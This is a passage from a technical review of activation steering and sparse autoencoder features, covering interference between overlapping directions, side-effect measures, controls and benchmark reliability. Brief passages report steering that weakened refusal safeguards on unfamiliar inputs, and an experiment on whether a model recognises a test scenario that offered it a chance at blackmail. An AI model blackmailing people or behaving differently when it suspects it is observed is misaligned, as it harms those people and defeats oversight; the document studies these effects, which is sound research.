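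*SteerCheck* (2026) rescaled a large set of directions so that each changed a model's output probabilities by the same total amount. Random directions, whose cosine similarity with the steering vector averaged −0.0007, had an average effect of 1.120 on the target behaviour, and 5% of them had effects above 2.349. The steering vector outperformed these random directions. Because the rescaling forces every direction to change the output, the figures do not show what a random edit of ordinary size would do.

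When the third assumption fails, the result is often welcome. Someone who steers a model from France to China wants the capital to change too, so an edit that left every other feature unchanged would be useless. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two features affects the other. It is therefore unsurprising that *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly.

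### Inner products and coefficients

When directions overlap, "leaving feature 2 alone" could mean keeping either the inner product h·d₂ or the coefficient on d₂ unchanged. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation h = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Adding 5d₁ to h raises the inner product by 5 × 0.6 = 3, but the new activation is 7d₁ + d₂, so the coefficient on d₂ is still 1.

To protect the inner product, one can first remove from d₁ its component along d₂:

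d₁ − 0.6d₂ = (0.64, −0.48)

This vector is orthogonal to d₂, so adding five times as much of it leaves h·d₂ unchanged, but the subtraction lowers the coefficient by 3.

| Edit | New activation | Inner product with d₂ | Coefficient on d₁ | Coefficient on d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Add 5d₁ | (7.6, 0.8) | 5.2 | 7 | 1 |
| Add 5(d₁ − 0.6d₂) | (5.8, −1.6) | 2.2 | 7 | −2 |

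Which edit is safer depends on how later layers read feature 2. If they take the inner product with d₂, the orthogonalised vector is safer. If they use the detector (0, 1.25), which returns the coefficient, plain d₁ leaves happy at 1, while the orthogonalised vector changes it to −2. In general, the direction to remove from the steering vector is the one later layers use to read the feature, which may differ from the feature's dictionary direction.

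An SAE's encoder estimates the coefficient. To do this accurately, it must discount evidence for one feature that another active feature already accounts for, which *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calls "explaining away". But the coefficients may not be unique when there are more features than dimensions. If d₃ = (0, 1) joins the dictionary, (0.6, 0.8) can be one unit of feature 2 or a mixture of features 1 and 3, and sparsity is the only reason to prefer the first description.

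### Orthogonalising against a second behaviour

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used orthogonalisation to try to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a user merely objects, while still having them correct wrong answers when the user supplies evidence. They took their directions from contrasting prompts, not a dictionary, by averaging the change in activation that the user's follow-up message caused for each behaviour. The cosine similarity between the two directions was around 0.6, and ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all combinations of model and dataset.

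They removed from each direction its component along the other, so each new vector is orthogonal to the other behaviour's original direction. This is the orthogonality that matters if the model reads along the original directions. The two new vectors are still not orthogonal to each other. If the originals have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the new vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.6.

The test covered 36 settings across four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with edits to the residual stream, attention heads or MLP neurons. Ma and colleagues called a setting selective if the model gave in to bare objections no more often than before and corrected itself more often when given evidence, both when the evidence was a reference note and when it was the user's own claim. Orthogonalising raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10.

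The gain was uneven across models. Llama-3.1-8B went from two selective settings to one, and the best setting for Gemma-3-4B used the original directions. In the best settings for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, correction rates rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The experiment used only one multiple-choice dataset, TruthfulQA.

One likely reason for the modest result is that the two behaviours rely on many of the same neurons, and changing the angle between their steering vectors does not change that. On the same dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential MLP neurons for one behaviour were also among the top 50 for the other.

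### Why a large dictionary cannot be orthogonal

A dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions must contain overlaps. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in two dimensions. The Welch bound, from 1974, says how large the overlaps must be. For m directions of length one in n dimensions, the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, is at least

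√((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which three lines 60 degrees apart achieve. *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (2012) notes that a dictionary reaches the bound only when all its overlaps are equally large.

By the same reasoning, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others, averaged over features, is at least m/n − 1. The table applies both formulas to a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B.

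| Features | Largest overlap, at least | Sum of squared overlaps per feature, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4,608 | 0.0147 | 1.0 |
| 16,384 | 0.0193 | 6.1 |
| 65,536 | 0.0205 | 27.4 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0208 | 454 |

Enlarging the dictionary barely raises the minimum overlap for a single pair of directions, but it raises the sum of squared overlaps between one direction and all the others almost in proportion. With 65,536 features, adding 10 units along one direction changes the inner product with a typical other direction by about 0.2. The squares of these changes, summed over all the other directions, total at least 2,740 on average, compared with 100 for the target direction.

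Random directions are close to the best possible average similarity. Their cosine similarities have a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, a figure that *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses to calibrate its comparisons. For 2,304 dimensions, this is 0.0208, while the Welch bound, the lowest possible root-mean-square similarity, is 0.0205 for 65,536 features. A carefully built dictionary can avoid the unusually similar pairs that occur by chance. Among two billion random pairs, the highest similarity would be about 0.13.

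Small overlaps also add up when many active features contribute to the reading of an inactive one. Suppose each active feature has strength 1 and an overlap of 0.0205 with the inactive direction. If the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of active features, to about 0.09 for 20 features and 0.2 for 100. If the signs are all the same, 100 features add 2.05, which is more than the reading of a feature active at strength 1.

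A detector with a threshold can ignore small leaks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that such detectors recover randomly chosen sets of active features with high probability, for sets of size up to order n/log m. Ignoring constants, this is about 200 active features for Gemma's width (n) and a dictionary of 65,536 features (m). The proof assumes that features are either on or off and that the dictionary's overlaps are small and evenly spread. Guarantees that hold for every possible set are much weaker. A classical result guarantees that a sparse sum is unique only if it uses fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) features, where μ is the largest overlap between any two features. This allows 24 features if μ is at the Welch bound, but only 4 if μ is 0.13.

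### The causal inner product

So far, "orthogonal" has meant orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that a model's training gives no reason to use this inner product. Their argument concerns the model's last step, which computes each logit as the ordinary inner product of the final activation h and an unembedding row u. If we replace every row u by Au and replace h by (Aᵀ)⁻¹h, for any invertible matrix A, every logit stays the same and so do the model's predictions, but the angles between the rows can change to almost anything.

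They therefore choose an inner product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal, and call it a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Male/female and English/French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not.

To find one, they assume that if you pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells you nothing about its value for a separable concept. Let g be a concept's direction among the unembedding rows, such as the average of "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and similar pairs. Let C be the covariance matrix of the rows over the whole vocabulary. Their inner product for concepts W and Z is then

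g_Wᵀ C⁻¹ g_Z

This amounts to rescaling the space so that the rows vary equally in every direction, then using the ordinary inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses this form to compare concepts for different languages.

The formula also gives a steering vector, C⁻¹g_W. Adding α times this vector to h changes the logit gap between the two values of Z by α times the inner product above, so the gap stays the same if that product is zero. In terms of the four kinds of independence, Z is protected because the writing direction has zero inner product with the reading direction. This protection can be exact at the output, because the unembedding rows are the only reading directions there and they are known.

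Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the inner product they defined, except for related concepts such as different verb forms. In contexts that called for "king", adding the male-to-female vector raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the logit of "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

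*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality reported in this line of work is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. According to a post on the same research, it appears "practically everywhere", even where it should not. This undermines the idea that the inner product captures the semantic structure of language. The steering result still holds, because steering leaves a logit gap unchanged whenever the relevant inner product is zero, regardless of why it is zero.

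The method also has narrower limits. Requiring orthogonality leaves n numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing them, so C⁻¹ is one convenient option among many. The concepts must have two values that pairs of single tokens can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that this rules out concepts like truthfulness. Above all, the analysis covers only the output. An edit at a middle layer affects many later components whose weights are unknown, and some of them compute one concept from another.

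### Training features to be almost orthogonal

Another approach changes both the dictionary and the model. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) started with an SAE of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on the squared inner products between decoder directions. They then froze the decoder and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so that everything the model computed had to pass through it. Finally, they fine-tuned the model around the SAE on mathematics problems.

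They also proved a bound on interference. In their setting, a model should respond to the feature strengths z but instead responds to the inner products Gz, where G is the table of inner products between decoder directions. Increasing one feature by δ then leaks δ times its overlaps into the others. If A is the matrix that turns feature strengths into output scores, the average squared distance between the ideal and actual output probabilities is at most

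½‖A‖² (average of ‖(G − I)z‖² + δ²S)

where I is the identity matrix and S is the sum of squared overlaps per feature. The first term is interference that is there before any edit.

The bound assumes that the model reads each feature along its decoder direction, so it leaves out the protection that separate detectors can give. It also leaves out causal effects between features. By the Welch bound, S cannot fall below 27.4 for a dictionary of this size, however strong the penalty. Because the squared distance between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2, the bound on that distance is informative at δ = 200, the strength used in the main experiment, only if ‖A‖ is below about 0.002. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their bound was loose even in a small numerical example, though lower overlap did reduce the mismatch there.

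The experiment used 12 features for men's first names and 30 existing word problems about men from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each of the 12 names was put into each problem. In each of 3,960 trials, the intervention switched off the feature for the name in the problem whenever it was active and inserted the feature for another name. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without one. The old name disappeared almost completely in both cases, and the share of correct answers did not differ significantly. In a similar experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased.

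Comparing each solution before and after the swap gave a more direct measure of interference. Higher text overlap and lower divergence in the features used both mean a more isolated edit.

| Penalty | Text overlap | Divergence in features used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty improved both measures slightly, but the two weaker ones made both worse than no penalty. If lower overlap were the main cause of isolation, both measures should have improved steadily as the penalty grew. The evidence that the penalty makes a feature easier to insert is stronger than the evidence that it protects the other features.

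With the strongest penalty, the model used only about two thirds as many features as it did without a penalty, and using fewer features may itself reduce interference. As Miller and colleagues point out, a person's name has no effect on the arithmetic. Correct answers after the name is swapped therefore do not test whether an edit can avoid changing something the model computes from the feature.

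In one trial, a feature active on aquariums replaced "Mike". The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages a year. The inserted direction evidently combined with what the rest of the activation encoded about a male character, rather than acting as an isolated aquarium concept.

### Overlap between features that occur together

A penalty on every overlap treats all pairs alike, although two features that are never active together cannot interfere on ordinary text. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account. The effective interference between features i and j is the product of three quantities:

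- the inner product of their decoder directions
- the share of inputs on which both are active
- the average product of their activations on those inputs

Two features with a similarity of 0.6 score zero if they are never active on the same token. Two features with a similarity of only 0.02 score 0.1 if they are active together on half of all tokens and the product of their activations averages 10 on those tokens. Uncorrelated features can still have a nonzero score, because two independent features that are each active on a tenth of tokens are both active on about one token in a hundred.

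Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 40 active at a time. During training, the overall overlap between decoder directions rose while effective interference fell from its peak. The directions of features that occur together became more separate, while those of other features were left to overlap.

They also compared SAEs whose encoder directions had to match their decoder directions with SAEs that learned the two separately. With separate encoders, features that were often active together tended to have decoder directions with positive overlap, but each feature's encoder direction was close to orthogonal to the other's decoder direction, as in the cat-and-happy example. Decoder similarities can therefore overstate how much one feature disturbs the SAE's reading of another.

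With separate encoders, positive and negative interactions between features together came to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and to 15–25% after opposite signs cancelled. Costa and Tolooshams state that these figures describe how the pieces of a reconstruction combine, and that neither a positive nor a negative interaction implies harm to the model's behaviour.

Steering creates another problem, because the measure depends on which features are active together on ordinary text, and steering changes that. Suppose the two features with a similarity of 0.6 never occur together, so their effective interference is zero and training did not push their directions apart. If an experimenter adds 5 units of the first feature at every token, both features are active wherever the second one is. Where the second has an activation of 4, their interaction is 0.6 × 5 × 4 =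 12.

### Adding several features at once

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, considers what happens as someone adds more and more features together. Leaks from many features into an inactive one are positive about as often as negative, so in a linear system they average out. A ReLU keeps only the positive ones. If the leaks follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation ζ, the average after the ReLU is

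ζ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4ζ

Zhou calls this a ratchet, because noise that would have cancelled becomes a steady push in one direction.

How much this leakage matters depends on the threshold. In the earlier example, the leakage from 20 active features of strength 1 into each inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.09. With no threshold, half of the inactive features in the dictionary activate weakly. A threshold of 0.5 is more than five standard deviations above zero, so almost none of them activate. Zhou also notes that the ReLU does not change the chance of exceeding a positive threshold.

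Zhou goes on to derive a critical number of features beyond which spurious activations become unavoidable, assuming random directions. If γ is the number of features added and δ the size of the dictionary, both divided by the number of dimensions, the published condition combines with the paper's own approximation for its safety margin to give

√γ + √(2(δ − γ) log(e(δ − γ)/√(2π))) = 1

For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the second term alone is about 14, so the equation has no solution. The same is true for any dictionary with more than about twice as many features as dimensions, which includes most SAEs. Even if the general picture is right, experimenters cannot use the formula to work out how many SAE features are safe to combine.

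Zhou's experiments used CLEVR features from a Qwen model that handles images. CLEVR is a dataset of pictures of simple coloured shapes. Averaged over 50 trials per data point, spurious activation stayed below 0.001 until the number of combined features approached a critical level, then rose abruptly. It rose earlier for the CLEVR features than the theory predicts for random ones, which Zhou attributes to correlations between attributes such as colour and shape. The experiments measured activity in the dictionary and did not test whether the model's answers got worse. Answers did get worse when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three nearly orthogonal directions together.

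## Measuring the downstream effects of an intervention

An edit's effect on dictionary feature activations may not match its effect on the quality of the model's answers. An edit can change many features without changing a word of the output, or it can change one word that affects everything the model writes afterwards. The side effects a researcher finds therefore depend on whether they measure feature activations or the output.

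### From logits to benchmark scores

The most direct measure compares the next-token logits with and without the edit. Let Δℓ be the list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so even a large Δℓ can have no effect on behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this problem by comparing probabilities. If p(z) is the probability of token z before the edit and q(z) its probability afterwards, then

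KL = Σ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For small edits, it is about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by p, and so grows with α².

Because of the weighting, rare tokens have little effect on KL. If an edit raises a word's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, KL is about 0.0007. But if the same change occurs at every token of a 500-token answer, the chance that the word appears at least once rises from 5% to 39%.

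Researchers can also encode a later layer's activations with a second SAE and record which features change. Duan added single decoder directions at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with α = 1, and measured a fixed set of frequently active features at layer 10. On average, 12 to 15 of them changed by more than 0.05, depending on the group of steered features, while KL rounded to 0.000. This measure can detect changes that don't affect the next token but may affect a later one. It may also include changes that never affect the output, and it misses rarely active features and whatever the second SAE fails to reconstruct.

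In other studies, researchers generate whole answers and have people or a language model grade them. Grading covers properties that no single token expresses, such as tone, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that sampling can hide shifts in probability. If an edit raises the rate of some behaviour from 0.1% to 1% of answers, a sample of 100 steered answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen warn against judging quality by how likely the text is under the unsteered model, because repetitive text can score well on that measure.

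Benchmark scores show whether an edit damages general abilities such as arithmetic, but they average over questions. If an edit breaks 50 answers out of 1,000 and corrects 50 others, the score stays the same although a tenth of the results have changed. Comparing answers question by question would reveal these changes.

### Estimating an effect from the gradient

For small edits, researchers can estimate the change in a downstream feature without running the edited model. Let φ_j(h) be the activation of downstream feature j as a function of the residual stream vector h at the edited layer. Its gradient, ∇φ_j, lists how fast the activation changes per unit of movement along each coordinate of h. Adding αd gives

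φ_j(h + αd) = φ_j(h) + α ∇φ_j(h)·d + terms in α² and higher powers

Dropping the higher terms leaves the first-order estimate:

change in feature j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h)·d

If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), d is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 3, the estimate is 3 × (0.12 − 0.08) = 0.12. The estimate is zero when d is orthogonal to the gradient. The gradient depends on all the layers in between and generally differs from feature j's decoder direction. Duan uses the formula to motivate predictors of side effects and does not present it as a tested prediction.

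The estimate becomes inaccurate for large edits. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that, in a similar approximation, the neglected terms grow with the square of the edit's size. So doubling α doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples the error.

Normalisation is one source of these terms. In the earlier example, adding 50 units to an activation of norm 100 shrank its other components by 10.6%. Adding 10 units would shrink them by only 0.5%. The first-order estimate of the shrinkage is zero in both cases.

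The gradient estimate also fails at thresholds. An inactive ReLU feature has a gradient of zero, so the estimate predicts no change for any α, even if a larger edit would activate the feature. Taking the gradient of the encoder's value before the ReLU instead shows how close the edit comes to activating it.

Layers also differ in how much they amplify an edit. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures this by adding ten random vectors, each 1% as long as the activation, and dividing the resulting change in the logits by the length of the added vector. Steering is likely to have unpredictable effects at layers where the average is high.

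### Stability and collateral spread

A feature that raises the same words in every context is easier to use than one whose effect varies. Duan measures this consistency as stability. If Δℓᵢ is the logit change in context i and Δℓ̄ is the average over n contexts, then

stability = (1/n) Σ cos(Δℓᵢ, Δℓ̄)

Collateral spread measures how widely the edit disturbs other features, relative to its effect on the output:

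collateral spread = average number of downstream features that change by more than τ / average ‖Δℓ‖

Duan's main threshold, τ, is 0.05. Here are both measures on three invented contexts, with a vocabulary of two tokens and four downstream features:

| Context | Logit changes | Length | Cosine with average | Feature changes | Number past 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.99 | 0.30, −0.08, 0.02, 0 | 2 |
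| B | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.99 | 0.25, 0.10, −0.06, 0.01 | 3 |
| C | (−1, −1) | 1.41 | −1 | 0.04, −0.07, 0, 0.03 | 1 |

The average logit change is (2, 2), and stability is (0.99 + 0.99 − 1)/3 = 0.33. On average, two features pass the threshold, and the logit changes have an average length of 3.80, so collateral spread is 2/3.80 = 0.53.

Duan also uses a version of stability that ignores the sign of each cosine, and its value here is 0.99. This means that the effects lie along one line, but it does not reveal that the edit raises both tokens in contexts A and B and lowers them in C. Anyone who wants to control a model needs the signed version.

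Stability needs a baseline because each context's logit change is included in the average it is compared with. Even if the logit changes in n contexts are orthogonal and equally long, stability is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three contexts and 0.06 for 256.

Collateral spread depends on the size of the edit as well as on the feature. If every change in the table doubles, stability stays the same, but the feature counts become 2, 3 and 3, and collateral spread falls to 2.67/7.61 = 0.35. Comparisons between features are therefore fair only at similar effect sizes, and Duan tries to match groups of features on effect size. The count also includes wanted consequences, such as the new capital when an edit replaces France with China.

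Stability can also be low because an edit's correct effect depends on the prompt. The France-to-China edit should raise "Beijing" after a question about the capital and "Chinese" after one about the language, so its logit changes will point in different directions even though it makes the same substitution each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that features' effects usually span several directions and rarely follow a single fixed one. Context-dependence matters most for features involved in operations such as copying, where the affected token depends on the prompt. One can distinguish it from noise by computing stability separately for each kind of question.

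### Controls for a steering effect

Adding a random direction of the same length tests whether any edit of that size would have the same effect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, applied this control to edits to SAE features meant to stop models from repeating personal details. They trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes. For each of three layers and four types of detail, such as names and phone numbers, they chose the feature that most reduced the log-probability of the correct detail. Their edit subtracted twice the feature's contribution wherever the feature was active, and the random control changed the same tokens by the same amount.

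Of the 36 combinations of model, layer and detail, 17 seemed to work when judged by log-probability alone. Only one passed a stricter test that also required the correct tokens to fall in the model's ranking and the selected feature to have at least five times the random direction's effect on both measures. When the required ratio was lowered to two, only three passed.

Random directions can be too easy to beat, because later layers may respond weakly to most of them. Lee and colleagues therefore also used the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same SAE, at the same length:

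| Model, layer and detail | Effect of selected feature relative to random directions | Other features with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16, names | about 1,995 times | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8, names | larger | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20, names | 0.37 times | 20 of 20 |

At layer 8 of Llama, the selected feature would have looked special if compared only with random directions, but many other feature directions in the dictionary suppress names at least as well. Layer 16 of Llama was the only combination that passed, and the edit there changed scores on three question-answering benchmarks by at most one point. In two combinations that failed, scores fell by between 12 and 34 points.

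Random directions also need the same grading as real features. *Many Are My Names* (2026) put both through the same 72 generations, language-model judge and manual labelling. Random directions sometimes changed the tone of the text consistently, though only towards a few moods such as "atmospheric" and "melancholic". They did not reproduce the effect of features that made a model act as an assistant. A consistent visible effect is therefore weak evidence for a feature, and the kind of effect is more informative.

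A sweep of coefficients shows whether a result holds over a range of steering strengths. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature for coffee's health effects that steered well at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. Other features in the same study had no visible influence below 10.

Sweeping the steering coefficient can also change the interpretation of a feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature that was active when the model said it was not human. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained this disclaimer, and at a coefficient of +1,000 none did. At +500, a contemplative philosopher's voice replaced the disclaimers, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In Gemma, a similar change to a collective "we" passed every coherence check. For another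 Qwen feature, the same rise and fall came from the model breaking down, so interpreting the curve also requires reading the text.

The remaining control tests whether an effect depends on a particular later feature. Suppose that editing a passage's language feature raises the logit of "Hugo" by 5, and the experimenter suspects that the effect runs through a later feature for French literature. The experimenter records the later feature's value without the edit, then repeats the edit while resetting the later feature to that value. If the logit now rises by only 1.5, the other 3.5 depended on the later feature changing.

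A large remaining effect is harder to interpret. Resetting one feature leaves in place any part of the concept that the SAE missed, and information can also pass through other token positions. When later steps involve thresholds, the effects of separate routes may not add up to the total. Liu and Chen's test for hidden routes, which kept later neurons within their ordinary ranges, is a looser version of this control.

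### Adding and removing

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If a behaviour occurs when either feature A or feature B is active, adding A produces it, but removing A has no effect while B is active. If the behaviour requires both features, removing A stops it, but adding A produces it only if B is active. Each result therefore holds only for the contexts tested.

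Lee and colleagues also tested removing features. They measured how much more likely a personal detail was in a text that contained it than in one with a different value, then set one candidate feature to zero just before the detail. For 146 of 150 features, the remaining gap was between half and twice the gap left by a random edit, and they call these features indistinguishable from random. But where the model had clearly memorised the detail, random edits hardly changed the gap, so a feature responsible for 40% of it would also fall in that range. The test is therefore strong evidence that a feature isn't responsible for most of the gap, but only weak evidence that it isn't responsible for a smaller share.

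Several features can also substitute for one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got the placeholder text by suppressing three features together. When they suppressed only one of the three, it did not appear in recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. They describe the features as individually substitutable but jointly necessary. The claim of joint necessity is doubtful, because they subtracted a fixed multiple of each direction at every token. Where a feature is inactive, there is nothing to remove, so the subtraction pushes the activation to an unusual negative value. Zeroing the three features together would be a better test of whether the model needs them to write recipes.

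The same difference between removal and negative steering appears in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda and colleagues found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" in Qwen's J-lens readout on ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognise puns and requests for wordplay, while removing the vectors' components was largely ineffective. For steering, they swept the coefficient separately for each prompt and vector and used the largest value at which the text stayed coherent.

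Removal may have failed because the vectors capture only part of the concept, or because the model doesn't depend on it. Negative steering can't show which explanation is right, because it may impair the model in some other way. Nanda therefore treats the result as preliminary.

### Specificity

An edit is specific if it changes its target without changing anything else. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this with entities that have several attributes. Given "Paris is in the continent of", an experimenter patches the feature for continent with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia, but the same patch should leave French as the answer to "People in Paris speak".

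The benchmark has three scores:

- Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the other entity's value.
- Isolation is the share of cases in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of cause and isolation.

An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and, if the model answered every unedited prompt correctly, an isolation score of 1. Its disentangle score is then 0.5, which is a more useful baseline than 0. In the original experiments on Llama 2 7B, SAEs had disentangle scores of 0.47 to 0.49, and the best method, a form of DAS that Huang and colleagues trained on both cause and isolation, scored 0.60 to 0.66.

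Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with every supervised method tested on RAVEL, particularly country and language, and latitude and longitude. With ordinary DAS, patching the continent feature also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because a city that moved to another continent would usually change its time zone. RAVEL rewards an edit that changes only one stored fact, even when other facts should change with it.

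Later SAE evaluations use a modified procedure. *SAEBench* (2025) encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects which feature values to copy from one to the other. Training the mask can produce a useful combination of features even from a poor dictionary. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, the SAEs still scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, close to fully trained ones. A good RAVEL score therefore shows that some selection of directions can make the edit, but not that the SAE has learned the model's own features.

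RAVEL covers factual attributes. For steering behaviour, Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

| Kind | What should stay the same | Example when steering towards French |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Scores on arithmetic problems |
| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | Translating into English on request |
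| Robustness | The control behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Translating into English when the request is oddly worded |

The examples are invented. Goyal and Daumé studied steering that reduces refusals of harmless requests. Their directions came from contrasting prompts and supervised training instead of a dictionary. In four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, steering mostly preserved general abilities and control behaviour but made safeguards less reliable on inputs unlike those used to build the edits. Good control scores on similar inputs are less surprising because they chose each steering strength partly by its effect on the control behaviour.

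Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included some test of general specificity, two included a test of control, and none included a test of robustness.

### When the generated text carries the effect

A language model's output becomes part of its input as it writes, so an edit can affect later behaviour by changing an earlier word. Nanda raises this problem for experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on whether a model recognises that a scenario is a test. They edited J-lens vectors for related words and then sampled long answers. The edit might have changed an internal belief that guided the model's decision, or it might only have made the model less likely to write that the scenario looked like a test, which could itself change its later behaviour.

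A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an unedited model mentions a test in 60% of answers, and behaves cautiously in 90% of those and 20% of the rest. It is cautious in 62% of answers overall. If an edit reduces mentions to 10% of answers but leaves the two rates of caution unchanged, the overall figure falls to 27%.

J-lens vectors are especially prone to this problem because each one is, by construction, a direction that makes the model more likely to say a particular word. Nanda suggests banning the same words from the output without editing any activations, as a comparison. If behaviour changes as much as it did under the edit, the words are enough to explain the result. The experimenter can also give the edited and unedited models identical text up to the decision and compare their next-token probabilities there. This prevents the edit from affecting the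 decision through changes to the earlier text, though the edited model may have to continue something it would not have written.

Nanda still expects some of the effect to be real. The scenario gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, but the unedited model never took it, even in answers that didn't mention a test. Leaving out any mention of a test therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause blackmail.

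### Whether SAE benchmarks are reliable

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the quality measures in SAEBench. Chanin reran each measure on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during SAE training, and, where possible, compared them with the true quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features.

Two measures that depend on removing features failed badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important to a classifier for one concept and checks whether classifiers for related concepts still work. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, then checks whether removing the features for one of them corrects the resulting bias. When these tests removed 500 features, scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On the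 synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of 10 features. At the same setting, TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely a dictionary matched the true directions.

The table shows how much some scores varied across five seeds on one Gemma SAE. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that one can distinguish from noise with 95% confidence.

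| Measure | Average score | Variation, as share of average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The most reliable measure, sae-probes, trains classifiers on a few SAE features across 113 datasets. It tests whether features detect concepts, so it does not show whether steering with them works.

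RAVEL's disentangle score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, varies much less across seeds than the cause score alone. The cause score has a standard deviation of 0.019. If the isolation score varied independently, the average would have a standard deviation of at least half that, about 0.0095. The actual figure is 0.001, so the isolation score must fall by nearly as much as the cause score rises. The balance between changing the target and protecting other attributes apparently varies by seed, and the combined score hides this. Studies that use RAVEL to measure side effects should therefore report cause and isolation separately, averaged over several seeds.

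Chanin could not compare RAVEL with known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model, whose true features nobody knows. The disentangle score has low noise, so it is repeatable, but the results with random decoder directions give reason to doubt that it measures the quality of a dictionary.

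## Off-target changes found when models are steered

RAVEL tests whether changing one fact leaves other facts unchanged. Steering a model towards a style, an opinion or more frequent refusals can have much broader side effects, and finding them requires testing behaviours and abilities that seem unrelated to the target. Such tests have found losses of general ability and changes in other behaviours, some related to the target and some with no obvious connection to it. In some cases the target score improved for the wrong reason.

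### Losses of general ability

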